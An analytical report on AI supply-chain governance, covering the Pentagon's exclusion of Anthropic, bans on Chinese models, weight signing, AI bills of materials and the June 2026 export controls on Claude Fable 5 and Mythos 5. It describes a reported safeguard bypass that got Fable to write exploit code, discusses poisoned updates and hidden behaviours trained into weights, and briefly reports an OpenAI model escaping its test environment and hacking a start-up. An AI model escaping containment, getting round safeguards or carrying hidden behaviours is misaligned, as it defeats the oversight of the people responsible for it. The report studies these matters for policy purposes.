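The courts also had to consider what Anthropic could do to a model that the Pentagon was already running. The Pentagon had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In California, however, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model. The weights stay the same until someone installs a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The government's lawyers then pointed instead to the risk that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update.

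The D.C. Circuit found the concern about updates sufficient. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. This concern is stronger than the one about switching Claude off, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out mainly because it had openly stated which uses it would not allow.

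The courts disagreed more directly about the government's motive. Lin concluded that it violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She pointed out that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the risk assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The day after officials completed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

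Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the measures. Lin was also judging a ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which looks much more like a punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own systems. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deliberately subversive, since it appears in the 2018 Act beside words like "sabotage", and that honestly enforcing a published restriction does not qualify. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and possibly being labeled a supply chain risk. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of that term, because sabotage is usually hidden and these restrictions were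 written into the contract.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive, which is a rather short record for a forecast.

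In September, a week after Lin's ruling, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quoted Michael saying that the company was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry. He was right, because Lin's order did not affect the designation under the 2018 Act.

### How far use of Claude fell

The evidence that this exclusion reduced use, at least inside the Pentagon, is unusually good. In early March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On September 10, about a week after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Work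 on Maven, a system that the software company Palantir runs for analysing intelligence, had moved months earlier.

Later reports suggest the Pentagon roughly kept to this schedule. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. A week later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

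The Pentagon's move away from Claude seems well established, but the claims that it lost nothing by switching are harder to trust, because Michael had written the case against Anthropic and Palantir had a large customer to keep happy. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. That may be so, but the Pentagon was replacing older Claude models with newer competitors, and it had barred itself from trying Anthropic's newer ones. Michael's point that the Pentagon should never have depended on a single model holds regardless of who was right about Anthropic.

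Some people kept using Claude where the ban did not apply. One official told Vincent that with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. This shows how a ban can move use out of an organisation's sight. It isn't much evidence that Claude was better than the replacements, because the official mostly blamed the government's platform, GenAI.mil, which had no API access, could not build agents and could not connect to an inbox.

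Civilian agencies acted faster than the Pentagon. The personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's directive, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Within a month, Judge Lin had issued a preliminary order that stopped the government from enforcing the directive. Anthropic's federal contracts survived, but that does not mean employees went back to using Claude.

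At the same time, other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Government officials were also discussing with Anthropic how to use it. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* observed that in June the company was both on a Pentagon blacklist and subject to export licensing.

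Anthropic estimated that it could lose much more than its Pentagon work. It told the California court that, if the government could enforce the measures in full, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut this estimate, but it came from the company seeking protection and was based on the sweeping contractor ban that Lin struck down.

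### Bans on Chinese models

The bans on Chinese models began earlier and for a different reason. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in early 2025, Texas barred it from state-issued devices, and Australia told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. These orders applied to public bodies and the people working for them. Private companies could set their own rules, and a civil servant could generally still use the chatbot on a personal phone.

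In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that the company barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app. He was concerned that data would go to China and that Chinese propaganda would influence the answers. Microsoft was also offering customers DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, which is consistent with the ban because prompts there go to Microsoft's servers instead of DeepSeek's. Hosting the model this way addresses the concern about data but not the one about propaganda. Smith said Microsoft had also altered the model to remove harmful side effects.

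A rule against "Chinese AI" needs to specify what it covers. It could prohibit sending data to a Chinese company, or using any computer to run weights that a Chinese company trained. Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model and release it under a new name, so a buyer who wants to avoid Chinese weights would have to check what even a model from a start-up in California was built from.

The evidence that these bans reduced use is weaker than the evidence about Claude at the Pentagon. The Pentagon had years of work running on Claude, so officials could count what they moved off it. Texas and Australia acted within weeks of the DeepSeek app becoming popular, when few of their employees could have come to depend on it. An agency can confirm that its firewall blocks the app, but that is little help in estimating how many people would otherwise have used it, or how many used it on their phones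 instead.

The reasons behind the two kinds of ban also imply different remedies. A Chinese developer can't do much about its government's power to demand data, just as a company with a Chinese parent can't easily escape Anthropic's own ownership rule. Anthropic could have ended its dispute by agreeing to the clause, though Henderson and her colleagues disagreed about whether it should have had to.

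### What a model learned from

Two models from different countries and companies can still be closely related if one was trained on the other's outputs. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using American models' outputs this way on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

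Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The complaint is about using it to copy someone else's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict when the aim is to build a competitor. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July, before the advisory. In the same report, a US official called distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

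An advisory is a warning and does not by itself forbid anyone to buy or download a model. Its effect on procurement would have to come through the decisions of buyers, and three considerations might influence them:

- A later rule could ban the model after a firm has built products on it, so the firm would have to replace it in a hurry.
- A company bound by OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms might not want to be associated with a supplier accused of breaking them.
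- A distilled model can pick up habits and errors from the model it learned from, though it need not pick up the safeguards that ran alongside the original.

None of these is decisive, and a firm that only wants a cheap model to sort its email might reasonably ignore them all.

A buyer also can't easily check the accusation, because a model's weights don't include a record of the text it was trained on. A model that identifies itself as Claude may have been trained on outputs collected directly from Claude, or only on web pages where other people had posted them. The accusing company's accounts and logs are better evidence, since thousands of similar prompts from linked accounts would stand out there. The stored records that many business customers disliked are therefore also useful for detecting copying, but an outsider would need access to them to judge the claim.

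### Signing the weights

People who hold the file, at least, can check much more reliably whether a copy is genuine, using two standard cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a digest, and changing even one weight produces a completely different digest. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The developer signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

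For a model, the process goes like this:

1. The developer computes a digest for each file. A large model usually comes in many files, along with settings and the table that converts text into tokens.
2. It puts the file names and digests in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key and publishes the weights, manifest and signature.
4. The user downloads everything and gets the developer's public key from a source they trust.
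5. The user's software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes every digest and compares the results with the list.

In symbols, let W be the weights that the developer published, W′ the user's copy and H the hash function. For a model in a single file, the user accepts the copy only if:

H(W′) = H(W), and the signature on H(W) is valid under the developer's public key

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. To find a different file with the same digest, an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, which no computer could do. A realistic attacker would go after the keys instead. Someone who steals the private key can sign a doctored model, and someone who controls the download page can replace the weights and the public key together. The public key should therefore come from somewhere other than that page.

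A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the key signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show how the model behaves. If an employee trained a hidden behaviour into the weights before the company signed them, the signature would still be valid. Signing could not have settled the Pentagon's dispute either, because the Pentagon was concerned about the signer.

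Legitimate changes to a model also stop it from matching its original signature. Many people run compressed versions of open-weight models, which fit on cheaper hardware, but compression changes the weights. The user then needs another signature from whoever compressed the model, and has to decide whether to trust that person as well.

### AI bills of materials

A signature identifies the finished file, but a buyer may also want to know what went into it. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is a machine-readable list of a model's components, based on the lists software companies already produce for their code. Two common formats for those lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models.

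A developer would typically create one as follows:

1. Record the model's name, version and developer, and the digest of its weights.
2. Name the base model, if the developer started from someone else's.
3. List the training datasets, with their sources and licences, and the software needed to run the model.
4. Sign the list, so that nobody can quietly edit it.

The buyer can then compare the list with its own rules. If a government bans a developer's models, a bank with 200 AI tools can search the lists for that developer's name instead of writing to each supplier and waiting for a reply. The search would also find the California start-up's retrained Chinese model, if the start-up had named its base model.

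That proviso is the main weakness. The signature on a bill of materials proves who made the statement, but not that the statement is true or complete. A developer that distilled a rival's model against its terms is unlikely to list that model. It could accurately describe the data as "synthetic text" without revealing the source. Contracts can penalize false entries, which provides some assurance when the supplier has a reputation and assets to lose. The list for an anonymous upload is about as reliable as the uploader's word.

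Someone still has to test the model, because the quality of its bill of materials doesn't show how well the model works. Even a complete and accurate bill of materials could describe a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

### Resale and cloud platforms

Many users reach a model through a cloud platform, a software product or a contractor, and never deal with the developer. Each extra company in between makes it harder for the developer to know who is sending the prompts.

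OpenAI forbids most such arrangements for Daybreak. Approved organisations may not resell access, pass other people's requests through their own account (proxying), build Daybreak into a product for customers or otherwise let outsiders use it. They can still use it in their work for clients. For example, a penetration testing firm may use Daybreak on a client's systems if the client explicitly permits it and the firm's own staff write the prompts.

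OpenAI does not give a reason for the ban, but the rest of the programme suggests one. OpenAI assesses the organisation that applies, so if that organisation resold its access to 500 customers, one approval would cover 500 companies that OpenAI had never examined. The logs would also mix all their requests under a single account, so OpenAI might not be able to tell whether a burst of suspicious prompts came from one attacker or 50 honest testers. OpenAI directs companies with customer-facing products to a separate partner programme, where it can presumably set terms for the whole product.

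Cloud platforms are a large exception to this caution, since reselling models is their business. Developers deal with them by setting conditions that apply whichever platform sells the model. Anthropic applies its policies for Fable and Mythos wherever it offers the models, so a customer can't avoid the storage rule or the approval process for Mythos by buying from Amazon. Some companies with products built on Claude may also pass on Anthropic's temporary exception to the storage rule to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

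How access works still varies by platform. A program names the model and the Daybreak tier separately on OpenAI's own API, but uses a single name for both on Bedrock, where OpenAI lists only GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. Developers can also lack a control they want on another company's platform, as Anthropic's exclusion of most Bedrock customers from its cybersecurity programme shows.

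To assess how much existing technology could support regulation, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules when people use a model. It finds that large commercial providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. It also cites Heim and colleagues, who argue that cloud providers can secure systems, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf. But checking customers is harder for prompts than for training. A company training a large model rents thousands of chips for weeks and is easy to identify, while prompts arrive in enormous numbers and often come from other programs.

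The rating given to 15 of the 20 means only that the technology exists, not that it would stop a determined opponent. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

Every company in the chain is also another point where outsiders could gain access. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. A developer may choose its partners carefully, but those partners have contractors, whose logins can give the same access as an employee's. Anthropic's security requirements for approved organisations limit what someone can do with a stolen or borrowed login.

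### Hosted and downloaded models

The answers to the four questions depend on whether the user sends prompts to a hosted model or runs a downloaded copy.

| Question | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed it? | The provider names the developer, who can change or withdraw the model later | The file carries a name, but retrained copies may hide it; nobody can withdraw the user's copy |
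| What did it learn from? | Mostly the developer's word | Mostly the developer's word, though the user can test the weights directly |
| Is the copy unaltered? | The user relies on the host | The user can check a signature, if the developer published one |
| Who stands in between? | The host handles every prompt | Other companies matter only for delivery, unless the user rents a server |

Downloading has a clear advantage on the third question, because a customer who sends a prompt to "Fable 5.2" has no file to check and would find it hard to tell if the host had substituted a cheaper model. Ansari includes hosts that lie about which model they are running among the threats that regulators would have to plan for. Attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, is a partial answer. It works only if the customer trusts the hardware and the host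 has not found a way around it.

Whether a buyer should prefer a downloaded model or a hosted one depends on which risks worry it most. A bank concerned about sudden changes may prefer a downloaded model, which stays exactly as it was when the bank tested it. If the bank is more concerned about newly discovered faults, it may prefer a host that fixes them without being asked. The user of a downloaded model also has more to defend. Ansari notes that controls on the surrounding platform can survive retraining, but a firm that runs its own copy has to build those controls itself.

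Claude Gov partly fits both columns. Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and could not see how anyone used it. The system gave prompts a risk score but could not block them, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were therefore only contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon had nearly as much control over its copy as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but it still needed Anthropic for the next version.

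## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off all customer access to Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them.

### From release to restored access

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

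Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, though Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

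| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | The public | Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | First letter | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Second letter | No customers | Listed US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| June 30 | Controls lifted | No customers until the next day | Listed US organisations |
| July 1 | Access restored | The public, with cloud platforms to follow | Listed US organisations, with other partners to follow |

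Some Glasswing partners waited longer for access than the public did. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the remaining American partners and the foreign ones, even though the export controls had ended. This may be why S&P Global (2026), writing in mid-July, described the reversal as partial.

### A licence requirement by letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Usually, a company checks a published list to see whether its product needs a licence. But BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public notice or comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.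 The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The letter applied inside the United States as well as abroad. Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the US makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the hospital software firm from the earlier examples gives a Canadian engineer on a work visa the plans for a controlled machine, the law treats this as sending the plans to Canada. The June letter applied the same idea to the engineer's use of Fable. A Canadian colleague with a green card would not count as a foreign national for this purpose.

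PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic faced penalties, including possible prosecution, if it disobeyed.

Bloomberg published the first letter on June 16. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

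Much less is public about the reasons for the letter. Commerce did not say in the letter which military intelligence uses it feared, and Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern. Axios quoted the main terms of the second letter but did not name the approved organisations.

### Whether a prompt is an export

Lawyers disagree about what the Commerce Department was controlling. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once advised the Justice Department on national security, considers whether it was the weights, the outputs or access to the running model.

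The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt. So a control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users. Rozenshtein points out that it might also have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The argument for controlling outputs rests on the EAR's definition of technology, which covers information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might qualify, and Anthropic would clearly have released them to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Commerce restricted the models by name and did not mention individual outputs. Commerce also did not specify which controlled items those outputs could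 help to build. The theory would also be a poor basis for controlling the great majority of Fable's answers, which have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

Access is the broadest target of the controls and the hardest to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. It added in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. Fable users receive the model's answers but not its weights. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it. That is decent evidence but not proof, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

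Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The EAR excludes compiled programs from the deemed export rule, even though someone can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. The comparison is good, but developers already distil models on a large scale, so the danger is not purely theoretical. However, distillation takes a great many prompts, so the argument would support a limit on mass querying better than a ban on the Canadian engineer's single question.

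Another difficulty is that the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but he wrote on June 15, the day before the letter became public. Mayer Brown and the *Harvard Law Review* were more sceptical in their later analyses. They had the letter's text, and its broad wording made Commerce's case harder to defend.

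### Why a rule about foreign nationals stopped all use

American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

A developer typically knows a user's email address, payment details and network address. These give some idea of where the user is, but location doesn't establish nationality. For example, an American and a Canadian who share an office in Boston would look alike to the developer, and an American on holiday in Paris would appear to be foreign.

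Business use makes the problem worse. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, which send prompts on behalf of whoever is using them. Anthropic may know only that a request came from the hospital software firm. To comply, the firm would have had to find out which employees and contractors could trigger a request to Fable, directly or through another program, and then check each person's nationality.

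Even a check that stopped 99% of foreign nationals would have left Anthropic exposed. If 50,000 foreign nationals in the US used Fable, to take an invented figure, 500 would still get through, and each prompt they sent could be a violation. A classifier that missed 1% of harmful requests might be good enough for a public release, but the letter made no allowance for a few mistakes.

The second letter avoided the problem by exempting each listed organisation along with its foreign employees. Anthropic then only had to check whether a customer was on the list, which it could do from the customer's account. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company could restore their access.

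The letter itself removed only foreign nationals from the eligible share of users, e. The rest of the reduction occurred because Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals apart from other users.

### The reported bypass

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, reported a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards.

An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* gave this as the reason for the letter and said the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the company's reaction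 to the concerns.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. On June 12, it said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. By June 30, the company had reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

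The company then tried the same work on other models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that Fable had blocked this kind of work only as a precaution.

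If those results are right, suspending Fable did little to keep this capability from attackers, who could get it elsewhere. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake, though Amazon and the government had seen the same report and could have objected.

The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more determined attacker might have obtained more. Officials could reasonably treat one flaw in the safeguards as a sign of others. But that reasoning applies to every developer, since Anthropic doubts that anyone can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

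Officials also gave different accounts of what the controls were for. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks, which implies that fixing the bypass would not have been enough. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the issue with the White House.

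### The terms of return

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model might still give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and doesn't show how well the safeguards would stop a different one.

One drawback was more false alarms for ordinary programmers. By Anthropic's own account, it had made its product somewhat worse for them in order to block work that many weaker models would do anyway.

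The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes this verdict to Anthropic, so it does not independently confirm it. The verdict is hard to reconcile with the decision to shut the model down, especially as Kessler named CAISI when legislators asked who in the department assesses such risks. CAISI may have tested the original safeguards only after the letter went out, or other officials may have set a higher standard.

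Anthropic also made several promises about future models:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
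- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, and US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Axios found it unclear exactly how the company had resolved the concerns. Bove noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a long fight with an administration that could switch off its products.

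### A severity scale for bypasses

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. It began drafting a four-criterion scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts |
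| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low for capability gain and probably for breadth. Sacks's description of a cyber weapon would put it much higher. The scale could not have settled the argument on its own, but both sides might have used it to decide what to test. Engineers can often find out in a day or two whether a weaker model can do the same thing, and it would have been useful to do that before the letter.

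The June draft included no method for combining the four scores, so it left open whether a bypass that gives experts a large advantage but is very hard to find is more urgent than a trivial one that is widely available online. Anthropic also did not propose a score at which a government should step in, which was the main point in dispute that month. It committed only to start work on countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases, such as attackers already using a bypass to devastating effect on power grids or banks.

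### The voluntary order of June 2

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much gentler approach. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set out a process that would work roughly like this:

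1. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
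5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The agencies had 60 days, until about August 1, to design all this, so the process did not yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable.

The White House also specified in the order that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for new AI models. Axios credited Sacks with securing the absence of a licensing regime. Ten days later, however, Anthropic needed a licence. This requirement doesn't strictly contradict the order, because the limit applies only to what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, such as those Commerce used under the 2018 Act.

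The letter nevertheless made the order's voluntary process less voluntary for other developers. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the order's process. On June 26, according to Mayer Brown, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, after sharing the partners' names with the government. No letter to that developer was reported. Anthropic had chosen a restricted release for Mythos Preview in April, but by the end of June the government was also requesting restricted partner access.

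### Customers, Congress and allies

The Next Web (2026) reported that one customer, the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. The company, which has employees in Canada, argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped the case once access returned. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI faced the same threat until there were clear rules.

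The court therefore never decided whether a prompt can be an export. This could easily happen again, because a control that lasts under three weeks will often end before a judge can rule on it, and the customer then has little reason to keep paying lawyers.

Other customers had more practical problems. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every tool that could call the suspended models, including software set to adopt the newest Claude model automatically. Opus 4.8 was available as a substitute, but some firms may have had to check their contracts, data rules and testing procedures before switching. Willison (2026) called the situation "nuts" in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

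Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technologies.

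Kessler partly answered the last question in July when he said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He was describing how BIS handles "is informed" letters in general, so his answer does not resolve whether the 2018 Act required more when Commerce used such a letter to control an emerging technology. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

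There is little evidence of how the suspension affected foreign governments. Axios wrote that the loss of the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, but it quoted no foreign official and gave no example. Allies may have complained privately, or the suspension may have been too short for most to respond. The June 26 approval did not cover foreign organisations in Glasswing, even those that defended the same widely used software as the American partners.

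### Rules since June

Commerce could have followed the letter with a published rule that applied to every developer. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could do this by defining the technical features that worried it and putting models with those features in a temporary category of its control list. Developers could then have checked whether the rule covered their models before releasing them.

The main rule issued since then covers hardware. BIS (2026) announced the rule, on remote access to advanced chips and servers, on November 15, and it took effect four days later. Data centres now need a licence for advanced computing equipment that they use to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This could stop a Chinese company from renting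 thousands of chips in Malaysia to train its own model, but it is not aimed at someone who sends a prompt to Claude. Because BIS attached the requirement to the equipment, it seems to have avoided the question of whether remote use is itself an export.

An older rule came closer to covering models. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that it had not been formally repealed by mid-2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that BIS has now repealed it.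 The repeal does not affect Commerce's power to send letters.

New powers over models may instead come from Congress. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled technology, but it was still pending at the end of June. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a start-up. Lieu had also signed the June letter to Lutnick, so he presumably objected to how Commerce had acted, not to the idea that a government might shut a model down. Even in its June 12 statement, Anthropic similarly accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so through a transparent process set out in law.

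## Open-weight release compared with controlled access

The June letter could stop all use of Fable 5 because Anthropic ran every copy of the model. Nobody can stop all use of an open-weight model. A government can order the developer to take down the download page, but by then thousands of people may have the weights on their own machines.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the conditions that its developer can attach to a prompt. But users then have to find the hardware that the developer would otherwise have supplied.

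### What publication removes and what remains

| Condition | What publication removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The developer's selection, identity checks and country limits | Licence terms, and the procurement rules of employers, customers and governments |
| Safeguards | The classifiers around the hosted model | Refusals trained into the weights, which users can remove, and any filters a host adds |
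| Records | The developer's logs and reviewers | Logs that the user or a host chooses to keep |
| Supplier | The need to trust a host about which model is running, for users who run their own copy | Doubts about who trained the model and on what |
| Withdrawal | The developer's power to change or cancel the model | A host's power to cancel its own service |
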